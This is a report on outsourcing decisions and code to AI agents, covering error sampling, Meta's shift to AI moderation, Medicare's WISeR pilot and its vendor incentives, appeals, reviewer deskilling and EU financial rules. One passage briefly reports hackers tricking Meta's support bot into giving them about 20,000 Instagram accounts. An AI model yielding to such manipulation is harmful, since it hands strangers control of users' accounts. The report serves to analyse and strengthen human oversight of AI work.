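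Sampling each type of claim separately can reduce the number of claims that need checking. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims involve flat roofs, and all 50 errors are among them. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten flat-roof claims. If the insurer sorted its claims into ten types, including flat roofs, and checked 20 of each, the chance of finding at least one error would rise from 63% to 88%. This works only if one type contains most of the claims the agent gets wrong.

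### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

Suppose 50 clerks decide 200 claims each, and each makes one mistake, no two of the same kind. Now suppose one agent decides all 10,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong because it misreads one exclusion in the policy. The quality team's sample is equally likely to include an error in both cases.

Correcting a clerk's mistake fixes one claim and leaves 49 others to find. If the team finds one of the agent's mistakes and understands the cause, it can search the records for every claim that involved the same exclusion, reopen all 50 and change the agent's instructions. Repeated mistakes are therefore easier to correct, provided the vendor has kept the records needed for the search.

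The agent, however, keeps making the mistake until someone finds it. If the team samples 2% of claims, on average about 50 people receive a wrong decision before the team sees one. That average doesn't depend on how common the error is, but a rarer error takes longer to find. If the agent makes 50 wrong decisions a month, the team finds one after about a month on average. If it makes ten a month, the average wait is about five months. A clerk who misread the same exclusion would do far less damage, because the mistake would affect only that clerk's claims.

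Human clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will repeat its mistakes, and an agent may handle two similar claims differently because the homeowners described the damage differently. But replacing many decision-makers with one system makes large groups of identical errors more likely. A new model or a changed instruction can introduce such errors overnight, so a client has good reason to take larger samples just after the vendor makes a change.

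One weakness in an AI support bot can expose thousands of accounts. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how hackers tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts they didn't own. People can fall for such tricks too, but a trick that works on one support worker may fail on the next.

### Meta's move from outside moderators to AI

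Meta has long paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts and remove those that break its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use these firms less over the next few years and rely more on AI. Here the client is taking work back and running the AI itself.

Meta (2026) promised to deploy the new systems only after they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would still play a key part in the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta reported that in early tests the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much content offering sex as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

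By June, AI was handling about half of Meta's review work. Several outlets repeated a Financial Times report that the company wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson applies the target to all content review, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* limits it to certain types of content. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that AI took over the first half of the work in 2025, so much of the change may have come before the March announcement. The figures count review tasks, so they don't show how many reviewers lost their jobs, although Hutchinson's headline refers to staff.

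People familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments, and that the plan would save billions of dollars. Meta denies this and points to the quality of the new systems. The company also cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, which Dupré (2026) relays in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees described "skeleton teams" trying to moderate the company's enormous platforms. One had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem before learning that those teams no longer existed. Employees said the AI often removed posts it should have left up and struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.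 Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected, and even knowing someone at Meta was little help in a complicated case.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts and found 10% more real violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose that a tenth of the human reviewers' mistakes were in languages the AI handles badly. If mistakes in those languages rose by 50% and mistakes in all other languages fell by 20%, the total would be

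0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.87

of what it was before, which is a fall of 13%. The average improvement is also much smaller than the early results from March, so Meta may have chosen those results because they were the most impressive.

Neither side's evidence is strong. Meta is assessing its own systems, and its statement doesn't explain how it decided which decisions were mistakes. The employees spoke during a year of layoffs, and they could see individual failures but probably not the overall error rate. Error rates for each language, based on fluent speakers' review of a random sample of decisions, would do much to settle the matter.

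Producing those rates requires people who can read the languages. Meta previously covered about 80 languages and expects its AI to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Where the company had no reviewers, even a mediocre system may be an improvement. But if it has nobody who speaks a language, it can't check a sample of the AI's decisions in that language, and ending vendors' contracts may leave it with fewer speakers.

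Sparing moderators from disturbing material is also a good reason to give some of this work to AI, and a company could accept a slightly higher error rate to do so. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that suit AI better, and Dupré notes that poorly paid moderators in Kenya had to watch some of the most disturbing material on Meta's platforms. This is a weaker reason for cutting the people who check samples or hear appeals, since they see far fewer posts.

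TikTok has also moved towards AI moderation. In August 2025 it put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk and planned to send some of the remaining work to other European offices and outside firms. A platform that adopts AI moderation can therefore cut its own reviewers while still using vendors.

### Medicare's rule that a clinician must review refusals

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a six-year pilot of outsourced decisions called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). In six states, doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, now have to request approval in advance (prior authorisation). Private technology companies decide the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which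 runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI, but a person must confirm every refusal.

Such outsourcing was already common among private insurers. Many hire technology firms to make prior-authorisation decisions for Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

The doctor sends the vendor a request with the patient's records, and the vendor should normally answer within three days. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. But a clinician with relevant expertise has to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor who treats the patient without asking first sends a claim as usual, and a clinician reviews it before Medicare pays.

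This rule puts human reviewers where a mistake is most likely to harm a patient. Approvals get much less attention. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% are also exempt from review for a year, according to *WISeR Model*, a notice from Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington state. Up to one in five of their requests may have been refused before the exemption, and nobody reviews similar requests in advance while it lasts.

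Besides automation bias, the clinicians have a reason to agree when the AI recommends a refusal, because they work for the vendor, which may earn money from refusals.

### How a vendor earns money from a refusal

WISeR's vendors receive a share of the money Medicare saves. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request is based on the treatment's average cost in the region. CMS then applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the vendor's accuracy and speed. Vendors earn nothing for requests they approve. Medicare pays its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such interest in the outcome.

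Vendors can receive up to 20% of the savings, according to a campaign group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Suppose a vendor at that rate wrongly refuses a $1,000 injection. Leaving out the discount, it earns $200 if the refusal stands. If a share a of such refusals is later overturned, the vendor expects to earn

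$200 × (1 − a)

from each one. That is $180 if doctors and patients overturn one in ten and $40 if they overturn eight in ten.

Several rules discourage wrongful refusals. According to The National Law Review, the vendor gets nothing if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, and CMS takes the money back if a later appeal succeeds. The vendor also pays for handling each resubmission, and CMS can end the contract if the vendor is often inaccurate.

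Most of these rules depend on the doctor or patient contesting the refusal. If they give up, only a CMS audit is likely to reveal the mistake. According to CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit, low scores for accuracy and speed reduce a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. In the example, a vendor with the worst score would still earn $180 from a wrongful refusal that nobody contested. The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent than the reduction in pay.

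### What happened in WISeR's first year

Within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six vendors about problems (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

| Vendor | State | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
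| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility and told CMS it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews. Even so, Zyter's failure to send letters is a clear example of a repeated error, because it affected every request, not just those handled by one careless employee.

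Two of the vendors refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the refusals were right. CMS chose these treatments because it considered them prone to fraud and waste, and some doctors probably sent incomplete records while learning the new procedure. Either could explain a high rate, but so could a vendor earning money by refusing too often.

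The delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, treatments that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. In comments in the CMS records, some doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients, who called the pilot "horrendous".

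The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* summarises. The researchers compared patients in the six states with those elsewhere, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

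The fall in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the vendors wanted, or the vendors may have fixed their early problems. The researchers couldn't determine whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. In an earlier Medicare pilot, CMS required prior authorisation for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). But the same document describes paying vendors a share of the savings as a new approach, so that result may not carry over to WISeR.

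WISeR also can't isolate the effect of AI, because it introduced prior authorisation, new vendors, a new way of paying them and AI all at once, and little is known about the vendors' systems. It provides better evidence of what a client can supervise. CMS noticed missing letters and late answers within weeks, because anyone with the vendors' records can count them, but a clinician has to reread the patient's file to find out whether a refusal was correct.

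CMS is better placed to do that than most clients. It audits decisions, and its terms let it require figures on how many refusals doctors contested and how many the vendor then reversed. Publishing the audit results would show much more about how good the decisions are than the number of refusals does.

### Whether appeals can replace earlier review

Meta and CMS both cite appeals as a protection against wrong decisions. A company could go further and let AI decide every case, with people looking only at the decisions someone disputes. That would be much cheaper than having a person review each one beforehand, but it would correct only some of the errors:

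share of wrongful decisions corrected = share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a vendor's agent wrongly refuses claims from 100 homeowners. If 20 of them appeal and 80% of those win, 16 get the right decision and 84 don't. In the formula for escaped errors, this appeals process is a check that catches 16%. To match a checker who catches half of all errors, about 63 homeowners would have to appeal at the same success rate. These rates are invented, but many people never appeal, and they may be the ones who find the process hardest to understand or are too ill to pursue it.

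The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. A vendor may receive few appeals because it makes few mistakes, or because its letters don't explain how to object. People can't appeal a decision they haven't been told about, as in Arizona, where Zyter had sent no letters.

Under WISeR, a doctor can resubmit a refused request, but a formal appeal is available only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient who can't risk having to pay may go without treatment and so never have a claim to appeal. CMS then has no successful appeal to justify withholding the vendor's payment. Such patients probably account for some of the fall in treatments, though nobody knows how many there are.

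Even a successful appeal may come too late. A patient who wins after two months has spent those months in pain, and a post about an election is of little use if it is restored after the vote. Appeals also shift the work of checking onto other people. Hospitals in Washington state reported adding staff to handle WISeR's paperwork. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, call for action on the burden that prior-authorisation requests and appeals place on patients and doctors. When a vendor saves money by dropping review, some of that saving may therefore come at the expense of the people it makes decisions about.

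Whether an appeal catches a mistake also depends on who hears it. An agent that misread an exclusion will probably misread it again, and a person who sees the agent's reasoning first may tend to agree with it. Meta has promised to involve people in appeals against disabled accounts but doesn't mention appeals over single posts, which are presumably far more common.

Appeals are more useful for detecting repeated errors than for correcting individual ones. Suppose the agent's misreading of an exclusion affects 50 homeowners in a month, and each has only a 5% chance of appealing. The chance that at least one does is

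1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

One successful appeal could then lead the insurer to the other 49 claims, including those of people who would never have objected. If clerks had made 50 unrelated mistakes, the same appeal would correct only one. But the insurer will find the other claims only if someone investigates why the appeal succeeded and searches for similar cases. If the appeals team just pays the homeowner and closes the file, the agent can go on making the same mistake.

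A client can estimate how many wrongful refusals its appeals process misses by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. Suppose they check 200 out of 20,000 and find that 10 were wrong. That suggests about 1,000 wrongful refusals in total, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be between about 500 and 1,800. The reviewers should not work for a vendor that earns money when refusals stand.

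Relying on appeals is most reasonable when a wrong decision does little harm, the person affected is sure to notice it, and someone can reverse it quickly and completely. Wrongly removing a holiday photograph usually meets those conditions, but wrongly refusing medical treatment or a roof repair before winter does not. In such cases, a person with enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI should review each refusal before it takes effect.

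## The knowledge a client needs to supervise a vendor

Anyone who supervises outsourced work, whether by approving code or reviewing refused claims, needs access to the work, time to examine it, the authority to reject it, and enough knowledge to recognise an error. A client can secure the first three through its contract and staffing, but it can lose the knowledge without noticing.

### A change that looks right

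Suppose a pension scheme outsources the software that calculates its payments. Members receive one-sixtieth of their final salary for each year they worked, with part-years counted in proportion. For members who joined before a merger in 1998, however, the merger agreement rounds their service up to the next whole year. One of them, with 20 years and 3 months of service and a final salary of £36,000, should receive

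21 ÷ 60 × £36,000 = £12,600 a year.

A developer at the vendor tells an agent to simplify the code. The agent removes the rounding, which looks like an old mistake, and the member's pension falls to £12,150. No test covers the older members.

A manager at the scheme has access to the code, a free afternoon to read it and the authority to refuse the change. The manager approves it because the new calculation is shorter and treats everyone alike. The colleagues who knew about the merger agreement have retired. More time would help only if the manager used it to ask somebody why the rounding was there.

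### How outsourcing moves knowledge to the vendor

Clients were losing the knowledge they need to supervise vendors long before AI agents. Once a vendor takes over a system, the client's developers leave or move to other work, and the vendor's developers learn the system by repairing it. The client's remaining staff may never hear what they learn. Drawing on case studies of vendors in New Zealand and India, Mathrani (2009) notes in *Key Success Drivers in Offshore Software Development* that software work also depends on local knowledge of what customers want.

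Clients hand over some of this knowledge deliberately. *Proven Practices for IT Offshore Outsourcing* (Rottman and Lacity, 2004) makes 28 recommendations based on interviews with 101 people at American clients, their vendors and their advisers. One is to train the vendor's staff in the client's business, which protects quality and lowers costs. Another is to overlap the vendor's on-site staff so that those leaving can train their replacements. Both make sense, but the second lets knowledge pass between vendor employees for years without anyone at the client learning it.

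The retained team is supposed to prevent this. *Feeny & Willcocks*, a summary from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, lists nine capabilities that a client should keep. Several concern the deal itself, such as the informed buyer and the contract monitor, while others require technical knowledge, such as the technical architect and the technical fixer. A pension scheme that keeps its contract monitor but lets its technical fixer go can still tell whether payments went out on time, though probably not whether a rule has disappeared from the calculation.

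Consultants have long complained that retained teams are too weak. BCG's *Orchestrating Value in IT Outsourcing* reports that clients considered only slightly more than half of the large deals in its sample at least moderately successful. It calls missing skills in the retained team a particularly critical reason for failure. BCG sells advice on such problems, and there is little independent evidence. According to *Retained Organizations in IT Outsourcing* (2016), hardly any research had linked the design of a retained team to the problems a client had later.

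### When the vendor's staff don't know either

Before agents, the pension scheme's manager could have called the vendor, where someone who had maintained the calculation for years might have remembered the merger. If agents now do the maintenance, the developer who answers may have read only a summary of the change. The agent can offer a reason for the rounding, but unless it can read the merger agreement, it is guessing from the code. Many of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed similarly complain that when they review agents' code, they have nobody to ask why it works as it does, because no person made that decision.

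Experiments confirm that people can direct an agent successfully without understanding the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own program, such as what a particular piece of code did.

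The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than those with the chatbot, but understood their programs much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who let changes through automatically answered 62% correctly. The file-by-file reviewers had started with more knowledge of web programming, so reviewing may not explain their whole advantage over those who approved changes automatically.

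In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored higher on a coding task, but only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of students who worked without AI.

Neither experiment tested professionals on a system they already knew, the case that matters most to a client. A vendor's developer who looks after one system for years will learn more about it than a student does in an hour. But if agents let that developer look after five systems instead of one, the time spent on each falls by 80%.

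### What programmers learn when AI writes their code

A supervisor needs general skills as well as knowledge of the particular system. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, name debugging, reading code, and understanding the concepts behind it as three skills that matter for overseeing AI-written code. To test how AI affects these skills, they had 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

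Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* reports that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

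Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
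| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. A vendor's staff work under deadlines, so they have a reason to let the AI write everything, which was the fastest approach in the table.

Other research on learning is less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 school and university students who learned programming with or without AI. Those who learned with AI did much better when they could also use it in the exam, but only about as well as the others when they couldn't. AI therefore doesn't always harm learning, though it may make students look more capable than they are.

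In one trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), access to AI raised people's scores on a later test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among those who had used it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that no existing study can show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the studies that measure learning are small and the large datasets on AI use don't measure learning.

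Supervising a vendor also takes persistence, since a fault in a pension calculation may take hours to trace. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. People who used AI for 10–15 minutes and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The experiments don't show whether the effect lasts or also occurs with code.

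### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Today's senior reviewers learned to program without AI, but they may not stay good at it. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. After AI became routine, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections to the study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

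A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one larger polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Because the trial was small, the true rate afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A moderate loss is therefore possible, but a fall of six percentage points, as in Poland, looks unlikely. However, the doctors used AI for only months, and a vendor's reviewers may use it for years.

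Interviews suggest that the loss can also affect checking. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff who used an AI planning tool said they had become less sharp at planning by hand and checking quality. One physicist said they doubted their own judgment even when they disagreed with the AI. These are self-reports from one workplace, without measurements of skill.

Comparable evidence for software barely exists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only developers' self-reports and industry data on code. In one self-report survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said they used debugging tools and read documentation less often when working with AI. Debugging was also the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, though practising less doesn't prove that the surveyed engineers have become worse.

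### How shallow review might produce weaker reviewers

Agarwal and colleagues describe how these effects could reinforce one another. Reviewers with too much code to read skim it, so they learn less about the system and find the next change harder to judge. They also write less code themselves, which weakens the skills they need for reviewing, and they give juniors less useful feedback. The process can work in reverse too, because reviewers who distrust a change and read it closely become better at finding faults.

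Agarwal and colleagues built this theory from opinion. They used AI to label the arguments in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. Early adopters and companies with something to sell wrote many of those documents. The researchers call the result a proposed theory that others still have to test.

Experiments offer some support for individual steps of the loop. For example, people who have an agent write their code understand it less. But nobody has followed a team of reviewers for long enough to see whether the whole loop occurs. A vendor could find out by testing the same reviewers with planted errors every few months.

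### Who will be a senior reviewer in ten years

Even if today's reviewers keep their skills, they will eventually retire. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, warns that organisations that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) called the problem a "Catch-22", because using AI well requires experience that engineers gain by doing the work AI now does.

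Suppose a vendor hires 100 graduates a year and 12.7% of its staff resign annually, the rate Infosys reported in late 2026. After ten years,

100 × (1 − 0.127)¹⁰ ≈ 26

of them remain. If it hires only 40, about 10 remain. To end up with 26 from the smaller intake, the vendor would have to cut resignations to about 4% a year. It could also recruit experienced people from competitors, but that doesn't help the industry as a whole if every vendor has hired fewer graduates. And because the shortage takes years to appear, a vendor that notices it in 2036 can't correct it quickly.

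So far this is only a possibility. Fan cites early studies in which junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI, yet the largest Indian vendors still take on thousands of graduates. The industry may also need fewer reviewers, since review agents improved quickly during 2026. But somebody will still have to give a better review agent the information about the 1998 merger.

For vendors that keep hiring graduates, what the graduates learn matters as much as how many there are, and their output may be a poor guide to how much they know. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming did better on the first task with the chatbot, but not with the agent. A vendor that promotes people for the work they deliver with agents could therefore end up with senior reviewers who can't check that work.

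Testing people without AI would help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and checked their practice records for signs that they relied on AI. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. One explanation is that these contests test skill without AI, so people reach them only if they have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, so it can't confirm this. A vendor could still ask candidates for senior posts to find the faults in an unfamiliar code change without AI.

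### Whether agents can restore the knowledge

AI agents could arguably give clients back the knowledge they lose by relying on them. Old systems are often poorly documented, and the people who wrote them have long since left. An agent can read the entire pension program in minutes, explain it in plain language and write the missing manual. *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites a study in which developers used an AI assistant mainly to understand code, although that doesn't show how well they understood it afterwards.

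The evidence on whether such explanations work is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations did better on the quiz. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code got 64% of the questions right, the lowest average of the four ways of prompting it. Both results come from a handful of people who chose to ask. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing coding agents to help developers learn as they work, but has no results yet.

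Agents are also better at explaining what code does than why someone wanted it. An agent could tell the pension scheme that the program rounds up service for members who joined before 1998, but it could learn the reason only from the merger agreement or someone who remembers it. A client could therefore have an agent list every unusual rule in a system and ask experienced staff to explain each one before they leave. This would take the staff a few days and give later reviewers, including review agents, explanations to check changes against.

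Taking the work back could also restore the client's knowledge, because its own developers would then repair the system. The closest precedents are offshore centres that clients own and staff themselves. Rottman and Lacity found that these gave clients the most control but also the most risk. In another arrangement, the vendor builds and runs the centre, then transfers it to the client along with the staff who know the work. PeopleSoft, an American software company, signed such a deal for two centres in India.

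A client that ends its contract and runs agents itself gets the code without the vendor's staff. How much it learns about the system will depend on how its developers use the agents. If they approve changes they don't understand, the client still won't know how its system works. Rottman and Lacity didn't measure how much clients knew about their systems, and their interviews took place long before AI coding agents existed.

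### What a retained team should be able to do

A retained team needs to be able to find out when something is wrong with a system and check what the vendor or an agent says about it, without having to understand every line. For the pension scheme, that would mean being able to do the following.

| Task | Knowledge it requires |
|---|---|
| Calculate an awkward member's pension by hand | The scheme's rules, including the 1998 agreement |
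| Explain why each unusual rule exists | Its history, or where to find the document behind it |
| Trace a wrong payment to the code that caused it | Reading code and debugging |
| Reject a faulty change and explain the reason | The rules and the code together |
| Restore the previous version or make a small correction without the vendor | How to test and release the software |

Four people might be enough, two who know pensions and two who can program. With only one of each, a single resignation could again leave the scheme without the expertise it needs. Each pair should also learn part of the other's job, because only someone who knew both what the code did and what the merger agreement required could have seen the agent's mistake. Rottman and Lacity recommend creating career paths for such experts, who might otherwise see little future in a team that mostly supervises other people's work.

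The programmers would need regular practice, which they could get by repairing some of the system's smaller faults themselves, since people seem to learn to debug by struggling with errors. This costs more than leaving every repair to the vendor, and a client with hundreds of systems can't afford it for all of them. It makes most sense where mistakes are costly and hard to notice, as with pensions, because few members could work out that their pension was £450 a year too low.

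The scheme could test the team twice a year. It would plant an error, such as the missing rounding rule, in a copy of the system and give the team one member's incorrect payment. The team would have a day to find the cause without calling the vendor. It should do one of the two tests without agents, because people who need an agent to find the fault will struggle to tell when the agent is wrong.

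## What the law requires and who bears the loss

Banks have a legal duty, among other reasons, to keep staff who can supervise a vendor. Financial regulators in many countries let a firm outsource a task but hold the firm responsible for the result. Most other industries have no such detailed rules, so a wholesaler, for example, depends mainly on its contract with the vendor.

### A bank can outsource work but not responsibility

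In the EU, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys information and communication technology (ICT) services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. Software development counts as an ICT service, so DORA covers a bank whose vendor uses agents to write code.

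The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, covers other outsourced work in its 2019 guidelines and has drafted a replacement. EBA's *Draft Consultation Paper on the Guidelines on Sound Management of Third-Party Risk* (2025) warns that outsourcing must not turn a firm into an "empty shell" without the substance to remain authorised. A bank whose staff could only forward questions to the vendor would be getting close to that. In February, DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April 2026 or somewhat later, followed by a grace period, probably of two years. On that timetable, many existing contracts would still follow the 2019 guidelines in late 2026.

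Replacing people with agents may change which rules apply. Invoice processing by clerks is an office service, but the same work done by an agent may be an ICT service, which would bring the contract under DORA. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* calls the distinction unworkable because most modern services combine the two, and notes that the bank has to classify each service itself.

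The United States, Britain and India have similar rules, though their legal force differs.

| Rules | Legal force | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | Binding law | Sets minimum contract terms and requires a register of all ICT contracts |
| US: interagency guidance on third-party relationships (2023) | Guidance without the force of law | Follows the relationship from planning to termination |
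| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS2/21 (in effect since 2022) | The regulator's expectations of how firms will meet binding rules | Expects plans for both an orderly exit and a sudden one |
| India: Reserve Bank of India's directions on IT outsourcing (2023) | Binding on the institutions they cover | Requires contracts to make the vendor liable for its subcontractors' performance |

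The Indian directions protect Indian banks and their customers. When a vendor in Bangalore works for a German bank, DORA affects it mainly through the contract, because the bank must include the terms the law requires.

### When the agent runs on another company's model

Suppose a German bank outsources the software that calculates its overdraft fees. The vendor's agents write and review the code using a model from an American AI company. The bank has no contract with the AI company, but it still has to manage the risk.

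**Due diligence.** Before signing, the bank must assess whether the vendor can do the work reliably and securely. *Solicitors Journal* advises financial firms to focus on how the vendor verifies the AI's output, since testing the model's accuracy is unlikely to be necessary when AI is only part of the service. If the vendor uses AI for both the work and the quality control, the bank can no longer assume that the checks are independent. It could therefore ask for the results of a test with planted errors and the number of people who review the code.

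DORA requires stronger contract terms when a service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. These terms must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. The vendor can give them access to its code repository and logs, but not to the AI company's systems unless its contract with that company allows it. This limit may not matter much, because inspecting a model's internal workings wouldn't tell the bank whether the overdraft fee was right. *Solicitors Journal* suggests asking for summaries of validation tests, monitoring results and details of how people supervise the AI.

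**Control of subcontractors.** EU rules that took effect in July 2025 require a bank's contract with a vendor for critical or important functions to specify which services the vendor may subcontract and on what conditions. The vendor must give notice of material changes, and the bank can end the contract if the vendor goes ahead despite the bank's objection. The company that supplies the vendor's AI model may count as a subcontractor, depending on how much the service relies on it. *Solicitors Journal* recommends a minimum notice period before the model changes, a chance to test the new version and a right to delay its use. A vendor can promise a delay only if the AI company keeps the old version available, so the bank should also check the vendor's agreement with that company.

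The bank must have an **exit plan** that lets it move a critical service elsewhere without seriously disrupting it. When agents do the work, the bank may need more than the code. *Solicitors Journal* lists the agents' prompts, workflow configurations, evaluation data and documentation of how the process worked. It also recommends that the vendor keep decision logs for a set period after the contract ends.

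The vendor needs a fallback in case the model stops working, but may have trouble providing one if it has dismissed the people who used to do the work. If agents decide 2,000 claims a day and a trained person can decide 80, replacing the agents would take 25 people. A bank or insurer that accepts "manual processing" as the fallback should ask who those people would be.

### Who pays when an error gets through

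Regulation determines whom the regulator can pursue, but who bears the loss depends largely on contracts. If one of the agents introduces a fault that overcharges 40,000 of the bank's customers by €25 each, the bank has to repay €1 million. If its contract limits the vendor's liability to €600,000, the bank loses at least €400,000, plus the cost of the investigation and any fine.

The vendor may be unable to recover its €600,000 from the AI company. *Solicitors Journal* reports that the terms for leading models frequently exclude liability for inaccurate output. It advises clients to ask to see those terms and to insist on at least as much protection from the vendor as the vendor gets from the AI company. A small vendor may also be unable to pay a large claim, whatever the contract requires.

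Whale (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* that a company that instead takes the work back and runs its own agents also takes on the risk of their errors. In the example, the bank would lose the whole €1 million. Keeping the vendor doesn't guarantee protection, though, because suppliers may resist liability for errors once they introduce AI.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

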